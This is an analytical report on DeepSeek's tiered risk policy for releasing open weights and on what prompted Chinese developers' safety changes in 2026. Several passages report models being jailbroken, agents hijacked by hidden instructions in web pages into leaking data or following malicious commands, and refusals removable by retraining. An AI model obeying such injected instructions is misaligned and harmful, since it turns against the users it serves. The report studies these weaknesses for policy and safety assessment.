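DeepSeek gives each new model a separate tier, from L1 to L3, for each of the four risks. It compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading models that companies offer only through a controlled service, such as GPT or Claude. A model's overall ranking does not count, because a model that is behind on average may still be ahead in one dangerous area.

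| Tier | Position in the risk area | What DeepSeek must do before releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the usual evaluation |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading controlled models | Analyse the model against the red lines, apply safeguards, consider a phased release and get the ethics committee's approval |
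| L3 | Equal to or above the leading controlled models | Analyse the model against the red lines, show a safety margin, record it internally and get the committee's approval |

DeepSeek said that at L2 it would prefer safeguards that still work after release, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), the most detailed account of the policy, from the technology site Zhidongxi. That rules out relying on a filter. Removing dangerous material from the training data would fit much better. DeepSeek only has to consider a phased release.

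Approval for the website and API is separate from approval for the weights, so DeepSeek could offer a model to customers and withhold the weights. Before releasing any weights, it must test the model on all four risks without service-level safeguards. In DeepSeek's *Nature* tests, R1 had done far worse without its filter, and under the new policy only the unfiltered results would be relevant to a decision about weights.

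This test would detect a model whose safety depends mostly on a filter, but not one whose safety depends on refusals that a user can remove. None of the published accounts of the policy mentions testing a model after retraining it to comply with harmful requests, which would more closely imitate what a determined attacker does with the weights.

DeepSeek also has to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, and what the model contributes to the risk. It records both a marginal contribution (presumably the danger the model adds to what people can already do with other models) and a cumulative one (presumably its part in a danger that builds up over many releases). If the risk remaining after all the safeguards is unacceptable, DeepSeek does not go ahead with the release and can pause it, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous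 ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

### An imagined model in the three tiers

In a hypothetical case, DeepSeek has finished a new model and wants to publish the weights. Its evaluators test the model for each risk and score the results out of 100, where a higher score means a more dangerous ability. The numbers here are invented, and DeepSeek has not said it would combine its tests into a single score.

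| Risk | Strongest open-weight model | Leading controlled model | New model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 40 | 75 | 55 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 60 | 80 | 50 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 55 | 70 | 72 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 50 | 65 | 45 | L1 |

The new model is in L3 for manipulation because it is slightly better at manipulating people than any model in either group, even though its overall average of 55.5 is far below the leading controlled model's 72.5.

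For weapons and loss of control, the usual evaluation is enough. For cyberattacks, DeepSeek compares the model's abilities with the red line and looks for safeguards that would still work after someone downloads the model. If it finds that the model can exploit known flaws in small networks but can't carry out a whole attack alone, the ethics committee might approve the release.

Manipulation is the obstacle to publishing the weights. If the tests without a filter show the model changing people's opinions in long conversations, and the evaluators can't establish how much worse the effect would be if someone ran a million such conversations at once, they would have trouble showing a safety margin. DeepSeek could not then publish the original weights. It could still put the model on its website, where it can watch for accounts that run thousands of similar conversations, or train a less persuasive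 version and test that.

Suppose a rival then releases the weights of a model that scores 60 for cyberattacks. DeepSeek's model is unchanged and still scores 55, but it now ranks below the strongest open-weight model. Its cyber tier therefore falls from L2 to L1, and the policy no longer requires a comparison with the red line for that risk.

### Thresholds that rivals can move

New open-weight models raised this threshold quickly in 2026. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% in July, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and much higher scores for the leading American models. If DeepSeek had used only that test, a DeepSeek model that scored 30% would have been in L2 while GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model, and would have moved to L1 as soon as Moonshot released K3's weights.

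There is a reasonable argument for tiers that move. If attackers can already download K3, withholding a slightly weaker model takes little away from them but deprives researchers and businesses of a useful tool. A company that alone kept a fixed threshold would lose customers and might not make anybody safer.

The argument has limits, because another open-weight model may still be cheaper to run, easier to retrain or better in a language that matters to an attacker. And if every developer compares its model with the most capable one available for download, each can release a slightly more capable model than the last, and these small increases can add up to a large one. DeepSeek apparently intended its instruction to record cumulative contributions to address this, but recording them does not change the tier.

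A bigger problem is that the tiers are relative, while the red lines are supposed to be absolute. If another company had already released a model that crosses a red line, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model that also crosses it would be L1, the tier that does not require a comparison with the red line. DeepSeek could still stop the release under the general rule against unacceptable risk, but the policy would not require the analysis most likely to reveal the problem.

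A model's tier is also a poor guide to how well it resists misuse. The August version of V4 Pro was weak against adaptive jailbreaks in Concordia AI's test, but it was less capable than the best open-weight models in every dangerous area. If DeepSeek sets tiers by capability, as most accounts describe, that version would have been L1 for all four risks. Most of DeepSeek's models may also be L1, since the company often trails the leading models by months. L2 and L3 will affect its releases mainly when it catches up or when a model is unusually capable in a single area.

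### Judgement, records and enforcement

DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Some reliance on judgement is unavoidable, because no benchmark score corresponds to a known number of attacks or deaths. Scores also vary between tests of the same model, as GLM-5.2's did on ExploitBench, so a model with similar scores could be placed in either of two tiers depending on which result DeepSeek used.

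But relying on judgement lets DeepSeek choose the tests, the models to compare with, and how to classify a model that scores higher than those models on some biology tests and lower on others. A company eager to release its weights could convince itself, in good faith, that a borderline model belonged in the lower tier. Published rules for choosing and combining the tests would reduce that risk without treating the scores as exact.

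DeepSeek's policy requires the teams that evaluate a model to be independent of those that manage its release. A new AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee above them oversees the policy, reviews major changes to it and receives risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice chairs. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the members come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams.

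The committee can invite outside experts but does not have to. All of its regular members work for DeepSeek, and some come from the teams that build and sell the models. Having a committee is better than leaving the decision to the product team alone, since a lawyer or a security specialist can object, but it does not give anyone outside the company the power to stop a release.

For an L3 model, DeepSeek has to record the safety margin internally, but ChinaTechNews notes that it does not promise to publish the full analysis, so outsiders may not see the evidence. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of what a model can do with a pathogen could help an attacker. DeepSeek could still show the analysis to a trusted tester, or publish the size of the margin and how it reached that figure.

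Both Liu and Guancha pointed out that the hardest decisions will be those where safety conflicts with commercial interests. As of early December 2026, no release decision under the policy was known, so there was no example of DeepSeek delaying a model or withholding its weights because of one of the policy's risk tiers.

### Model cards and protection after release

DeepSeek said it would publish a model card, a short document describing the model, with every general-purpose model, and a technical report where appropriate. This is the easiest of its promises for outsiders to check. Each card is to give the version, size, licence, intended uses and known limitations, and to describe the training data, including how DeepSeek handled personal information in it.

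The card must also state that DeepSeek has evaluated the model under the policy. According to 程, this statement lists the risks evaluated, summarises the test results, including any from outsiders, and gives the reasons for the release. If the summaries include scores, that would be a large change, because SemiAnalysis found that safety results at or before launch were very rare. A card that only confirmed that DeepSeek had done an evaluation would count as a safety disclosure but not as a safety result.

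DeepSeek described three layers of protection. To make the model itself safer, it filters the training data and trains with labelled examples and reinforcement learning. On its own service, it adds filters. For open weights, it relies on the model card and on licence and usage terms that cover the four kinds of harm. After release, it monitors public reports and research about its models and accepts reports of problems through a published contact address or form.

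The licence terms may be weaker than they sound. DeepSeek releases its weights mainly under the MIT licence, which lets people use software for any purpose. Unless the company adds restrictions for future models, its usage terms will apply only to people who use its own service. Even a strict licence would not deter someone planning a biological attack, though it could deter an ordinary business from careless uses.

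The contact channel is a modest but practical improvement for researchers who find a jailbreak, though DeepSeek did not offer them a reward. The company also promised to protect its unreleased weights from theft, which will become more important if it ever withholds an L3 model's weights because they are too dangerous to publish.

### DeepSeek's case for open weights

DeepSeek began the policy by saying that it would continue to publish its models' weights, and that it aimed to manage the risks of open weights while keeping their benefits. It did not treat openness as a risk in itself, but some developers took the policy as a sign that the company would stop publishing weights.

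DeepSeek argued that open weights speed up academic research, help businesses build new products, and let outsiders examine a model and check claims about it. It said a hospital or bank could run the model on its own computers and keep its data there. Users could also add defences suited to their own systems, and would depend less on one supplier whose service might fail. Network defenders could use a local model to look for weaknesses in their networks, and programmers could build new safety tools for everyone.

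The early tests of R1 support the point about outside examination, and running the model locally addresses the complaint about data that led to most of the government bans.

However, outsiders examine the weights too late to stop a release. Researchers would also get most of the benefits from a model that was a little less capable in one dangerous area. The strongest case for DeepSeek's tiers is that they would hold back only the few models for which this difference is large, but that will depend on how the company applies them.

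### Other Chinese developers

ChinaTechNews described the policy as China's first frontier risk framework written specifically for open weights. No comparable framework from Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba or the Shanghai developer MiniMax was found, though some of them may have internal policies or less prominent documents. Z.ai described to the Future of Life Institute a policy of telling a regulator about a model too dangerous to release. That would be one part of a framework, but it leaves open how Z.ai would decide a model was too dangerous.

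Shortly before DeepSeek published its policy, Alibaba and Tencent said they would reduce the ability of their advanced models to carry out cyberattacks, citing the risks of releasing the weights, 观察者网 reported. They promised to change the models themselves rather than set a rule for deciding when to release them. The value of this promise depends on the method, since an attacker could probably undo a change to a finished model more easily than restore knowledge left out of its training data. Either method would also make the models less useful to security teams who need the same skills for defence.

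## Whether foreign criticism caused the changes

Foreign criticism probably contributed to some of the changes, but other explanations fit most of them at least as well. Peer review is the best-documented cause, because DeepSeek added safety details to its *Nature* paper in response to the referees. Much of the wording in DeepSeek's December 2026 policy resembles European rules, while its ethics committee resembles one that Chinese rules describe. Ordinary foreign criticism best explains the improvement in DeepSeek V4 Pro between April and August 2026, but the evidence is mostly timing.

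Timing helps to distinguish the explanations, since a cause must come before its effect. Foreign criticism is a more likely cause if developers fixed what their critics had complained about and if the most criticised firm changed most. A law that covers all four developers should have affected all four.

| Explanation | What to expect if it was the main cause |
|---|---|
| Foreign criticism | Changes follow particular criticisms, fix the faults critics named and are largest at DeepSeek |
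| Journal peer review | Safety results appear in reviewed papers and not in others |
| Chinese rules and standards | Changes follow Chinese dates and categories, at all four firms |
| EU law | Changes use the EU's terms and come around August 2026 |
| Investors and business customers | Firms disclose more before a listing or funding round |
| Rising capability | Firms act as models become more dangerous, whether or not anyone criticised them |

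Companies' own explanations are less useful. According to IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, DeepSeek wrote in its policy that models had become much more capable and that a growing body of research pointed to systemic risks. That supports the last explanation in the table. But a Chinese company has little to gain from saying it gave in to foreign pressure, so its silence about its critics is only weak evidence that they had no effect.

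### Foreign criticism

DeepSeek received far more foreign criticism than the other three developers, and it is the only one known to have published a risk framework or commissioned a published outside assessment. Chinese and EU rules also apply to its competitors, so the rules alone don't explain why DeepSeek acted first. Part of the framework also matches the criticism. CAISI had tested DeepSeek's downloaded weights without the website's filter, and the framework requires the same kind of test before any release of weights.

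The timing best fits the idea that foreign criticism caused the changes in the case of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. In May and June 2026, FAR.AI and Neo Research showed that old jailbreaks still worked on it. In August, DeepSeek released a new version that Concordia AI found substantially safer. Two or three months is enough time to train a model to refuse more requests.

However, earlier criticism had no such effect. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and released V3.1 in August, and CAISI found both easy to jailbreak. CAISI's report that September was the most official criticism DeepSeek had received, yet the V3.2 and V4 papers contained no safety section. DeepSeek also left agent hijacking out of its policy, although it was one of CAISI's main findings. DeepSeek updates its models every few months, so it would probably have released a new version after the May and June tests anyway.

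Moonshot published its red-team results in July 2025, when foreigners had hardly tested its models, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted attacks better than DeepSeek's models did. This suggests that a firm could improve without being criticised itself. But Moonshot compared K2 with DeepSeek's R1 and V3, so the bad publicity about R1 may have made safety a selling point for DeepSeek's competitors. If so, foreign criticism of DeepSeek also affected other firms, and comparing more and less criticised firms would not detect this effect.

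### Chinese industry's reply and the CNAS report

In February 2026, Chinese industry figures told the South China Morning Post that Chinese companies were reducing AI's risks in their own way and that nobody should judge them by Western standards, according to The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism*. A developer that takes this view has little reason to change its practice because of a bad score from an American company or institute.

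Tu Jinhao, a former DeepSeek researcher, said on a podcast that the drive to catch up with the United States had overshadowed safety work in China and that most computing power went into training models, according to tech360.tv's *Chinese AI Companies Defend Their Safety Practices Amid Western Criticism*. If Tu is right, the main foreign influence on safety was competition, which made safety worse.

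*Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called advanced Chinese AI a "serious and growing threat" to US national security. Remler argued that it's a mistake to ask only how far Chinese models are behind American ones, because a model that can run a cyberattack on its own is dangerous even if an American model could do it better.

Against the cultural argument, Remler says that China's AI rules are an instrument of political control and "not about safety in the Western sense". The rules require models to reflect "socialist core values", for example. The Chinese reply is that the critics have political and commercial motives. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University in Shanghai, quoted in East View Press' *AI for Good Major Countries Should Shoulder Their Responsibility*, described "organized smear campaigns" by American lobbying groups.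 Lu said these groups want tougher sanctions on China and protection for American firms' market share.

Both sides are partly right. Objecting to Western standards is reasonable when a test covers political opinions, on which the two governments want different answers. That objection doesn't explain the jailbreak results, because Chinese testers found similar weaknesses and DeepSeek's own filter forbids instructions for making weapons. Remler cited the finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions. By June 2026, that figure was nine months old and applied to models that DeepSeek had since replaced. In July, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better in CAISI's hijacking tests.

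The CNAS report also helps explain why this kind of criticism might not change Chinese practice. All six of Remler's recommendations are for the US government. Two of them are that the Commerce Department should publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a Chinese model's release and set testing standards for cloud companies that host such models. Neither would reward a Chinese developer for doing its own tests. Remler also thinks the biggest risks come from China's political system, and Z.ai or Moonshot couldn't remove those risks by training a model to refuse more requests.

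Developers also faced little penalty for ignoring the critics. Remler complained that Western researchers had concentrated on American models and given Chinese developers "a free pass", and wrote that no Chinese AI developer had faced US sanctions since 2024. That overlooks the export restrictions placed on Z.ai in January 2025, if those count as sanctions, but they came before the criticism of R1 and had nothing to do with jailbreaks.

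### Peer review

The case for peer review is simple. Of DeepSeek's major papers, only the one that went through *Nature*'s referees had detailed safety results.

Some of the referees were foreign critics with leverage that Cisco and CAISI lacked. Their influence seems to have ended when the paper came out, and it changed what DeepSeek disclosed about an existing model but didn't change the model itself. Peer review therefore can't explain the safer V4 Pro or the risk policy.

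### Chinese rules and standards

Chinese rules are an obvious possible explanation because developers have to obey them. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator responsible for the compulsory security assessments, released AI safety standards in March 2025. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) notes that these had been in preparation since at least February 2024, long before R1, and argues that they serve the Communist Party's control of information. The standards could explain much of what DeepSeek's website filter blocks, but they are a poor explanation for better resistance to requests about weapons.

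Official interest in more severe dangers also predates R1. TC260, China's main standards body for AI safety, published an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and version 2.0 in September 2025. The framework is guidance that lists risks and suggests ways to reduce them, and TC260 then writes standards to put it into practice. The 2024 version already covered the loss of human control and the use of AI to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Version 2.0 lists "challenges to existing social order" as a risk, as Remler points out, so it mixes these dangers with political ones.

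TC260 published its plan for the standards in January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1. In February, China launched an association that describes itself as the counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Its founders had probably begun work before anyone jailbroke R1.

DeepSeek's ethics committee is the clearest sign that Chinese rules influenced its policy. National ethics review rules, in force since December 2023, require companies to set up a science and technology ethics committee if their AI research touches on ethically sensitive areas. The committee must have at least seven members, including a chair and vice chairs. DeepSeek's committee fits that description and has almost the same name, so the rules probably require DeepSeek to have it, although that depends on which research counts as sensitive.

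DeepSeek's committee only partly matches the national rules, which also call for members from outside the organisation. Its regular members all come from DeepSeek's own teams, according to Liu of the business news service Yicai. DeepSeek also gave the committee the power to approve or block the release of model weights, which goes beyond having a committee to satisfy the rules.

Chinese testers reported some of the same safety problems as foreign critics. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in July 2025. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". The tests appear to have measured how safely the models handled programming tasks. CAICT also reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful answers rose by 200% under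 attack.

Chinese rules don't explain why a company would publish such results. In an interview that ChinAI summarises, Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, said that the rules for the most advanced models don't require regular red-teaming and rely mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government. A company can comply without telling the public anything, which fits the very low rate of published safety results.

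Domestic pressure is a better explanation than foreign criticism for GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents, became very popular in China in early 2026. Thirteen Chinese companies signed commitments on agent safety in February. In mid-March, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions in web pages could make OpenClaw leak data, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. Foreign criticism is also a possible explanation, because CAISI had criticised DeepSeek for vulnerability to hijacking in September 2025, but the Chinese warnings were more recent and concerned software that Z.ai's customers might use.

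TC260 also made agent safety and guardrails two of its priorities for standards in 2026. Its new AI safety group discussed the need to anticipate frontier risks, but biological weapons and loss of control were not on the list of immediate priorities. Chinese standards on those dangers were therefore still at an early stage when DeepSeek wrote its policy.

The industry ministry's newest benchmark came too late to explain most of the changes. According to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026), a research centre under the ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build it on 13 July 2026. It will test jailbreaks and cover 31 risks and six qualities: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. DeepSeek released the safer V4 Pro only a month later, when the benchmark was still unfinished,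 though the company could have prepared for it.

DeepSeek may also have wanted to prevent stricter rules. In spring 2026, AI Safety in China reported that two legal scholars at Tongji University had proposed sorting open-source models into three levels by capability and how far they could spread. DeepSeek's three tiers for open weights are broadly similar. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, media reports after Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference that year suggested that access to Chinese open-source models might be restricted. A policy that defended open weights but promised to withhold the most dangerous ones would have been a sensible response, but there is no direct evidence that DeepSeek adopted its policy for this reason.

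### EU law

DeepSeek's choice of words is the best evidence for the influence of EU law. The policy, as quoted by IT之家, gives two names for the dangers it covers, "systemic risks" and "frontier risks", and uses the first in the rest of the document. "Systemic risk" is a legal term in the EU's AI Act. The Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, whose red lines DeepSeek uses, put "frontier" in the title of their framework. However, Chinese legal scholars sometimes call AI risks systemic too, so the term alone is weak evidence.

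Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models on the European market.

| | EU code of practice and AI Act | DeepSeek's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities that create the risk | "High-impact capabilities" | "High-impact dual-use capabilities" |
| Named risks | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
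| Where the risk comes from | Capabilities, propensities, affordances and context | Capabilities, tendencies, available resources and deployment environment |
| Safety margin | Required for every systemic risk | Required for L3 models |
| What the company publishes | A summarised version of its framework, if needed | A "policy summary" |
| Risk tiers | Measurable, and defined by capability | Relative to other companies' models, with expert judgement |

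The list of risks doesn't settle the matter. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission, also names cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the code's categories. DeepSeek left out radiological and nuclear weapons, as did the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, so it could easily have taken its list from them. The sources of risk are more distinctive, and a comparison with 刘's summary of the policy shows that the code has the same four in the same order. "Affordances" is the code's word for what a model has access to, such as tools.

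Even DeepSeek's tier boundaries have European parallels. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which is similar to DeepSeek's boundary for L3. The code exempts a model from its rules against theft if a more capable model is available for download, which is similar to DeepSeek's definition of L1. The EU uses these comparisons for other purposes, but DeepSeek would have seen both if it had read the code.

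The dates also fit this explanation. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). From then on, the Commission could demand information, get access to a model or order its recall. DeepSeek released the new V4 Pro eleven days after these powers began and published its policy in December. Five weeks before the policy, the Commission published DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which explains how a company should divide responsibility for systemic risk among its staff. This document could be a second reason for the ethics committee, although the committee's size and name come from China.

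DeepSeek's choice of tester suggests the same conclusion. Concordia AI called its report on V4 Pro a "systemic risk assessment" and said that DeepSeek couldn't revise or veto the findings. Concordia AI's fee did not depend on the results. Under the code, outside evaluators should similarly be free of the developer's control. The European AI Office had chosen Concordia AI in 2026 as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on who should qualify to do such evaluations.

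There are also signs that DeepSeek was not simply following the code. A company following it would have its framework ready at least two weeks before putting a model on the European market, and would assess the model's risks before release. DeepSeek published its policy more than seven months after V4 Pro first came out, and Concordia AI's report on the August version took three months. Tiers that depend on expert judgement might also fail the code's requirement that tiers be measurable. The file disappeared from DeepSeek's website within a day, which is odd if the company needed a public summary for European regulators.

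It is also unclear whether the duties for systemic risk applied to DeepSeek. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models it covers. DeepSeek's models were usually some months behind these. If EU law alone had been enough to prompt a policy, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai should have published frameworks too. EU law is therefore a good explanation for how DeepSeek wrote its policy, but a less certain explanation for its decision to have one.

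### Investors and business customers

A company that wants to raise money may publish safety information to reassure investors. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute noted that Z.ai had become more open about how it assesses risks, and Z.ai told the institute about an outside test of GLM-4.6. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and in February it published a GLM-5 report without SafetyBench scores. This sequence is consistent with Z.ai mainly trying to impress investors before the listing, but a few documents from one company are weak evidence. Investors also mostly want to know about legal and commercial risks, which a company can describe without giving a jailbreak score.

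Other comparisons don't support the idea. Alibaba's shares had traded publicly for more than a decade when its Qwen team published the Qwen3 report without safety results. Moonshot, which was still private, published the most detailed tests of mid-2025. DeepSeek was apparently raising money before it released its policy, since a headline on 19 November beside 刘's article mentions 31 investors in a funding round. But if they had already agreed to invest, the policy came too late to persuade them.

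Business customers are a more plausible influence, especially in Europe. *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reported in October that regulators worried companies choosing cheaper Chinese AI might be taking on significant risks without knowing it. A compliance officer at a bank could justify that choice with a model card and a written risk policy, both of which DeepSeek has now promised. However, ChinaTechNews notes that companies under EU rules may still have to do their own tests.

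Customers also kept using Chinese models that had no safety results, and some paid for models that never refused security work. Commercial pressure therefore gave developers a reason to publish reassuring documents, but not necessarily to train stronger refusals.

### Rising capability and the American example

DeepSeek's explanation, that models had become more capable, fits the timing of its policy well. By July 2026, Kimi K3 could already attack poorly defended company networks. Alibaba and Tencent promised to limit their models' hacking abilities shortly before DeepSeek published its policy. Foreigners had criticised Alibaba and Tencent much less than DeepSeek, so a danger common to all three companies explains their actions better than criticism of DeepSeek does.

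American companies offered a model for how to respond. 刘 compared DeepSeek's policy with two American announcements from the previous month. On 18 November, OpenAI said it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a speed limit on AI that improves itself. DeepSeek is very unlikely to have written its policy in the three days after Amodei's proposal. But American companies had published risk frameworks for years, and Amodei had described Anthropic's in the February 2025 interview in which he criticised DeepSeek.

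DeepSeek did not just copy other developers. Its separate approval for open weights addresses a problem that Anthropic avoids by keeping its models closed. Concordia AI's tests of V4 Pro showed that DeepSeek's models were not the most dangerous available, so if capability was the reason for the changes, DeepSeek was preparing for later models.

This explanation also overlaps with foreign criticism, because much of the public evidence that Chinese models were becoming dangerous came from CAISI, UK AISI and other foreign testers. DeepSeek could have dismissed their judgement of its safety practice and still taken their measurements of hacking ability seriously.
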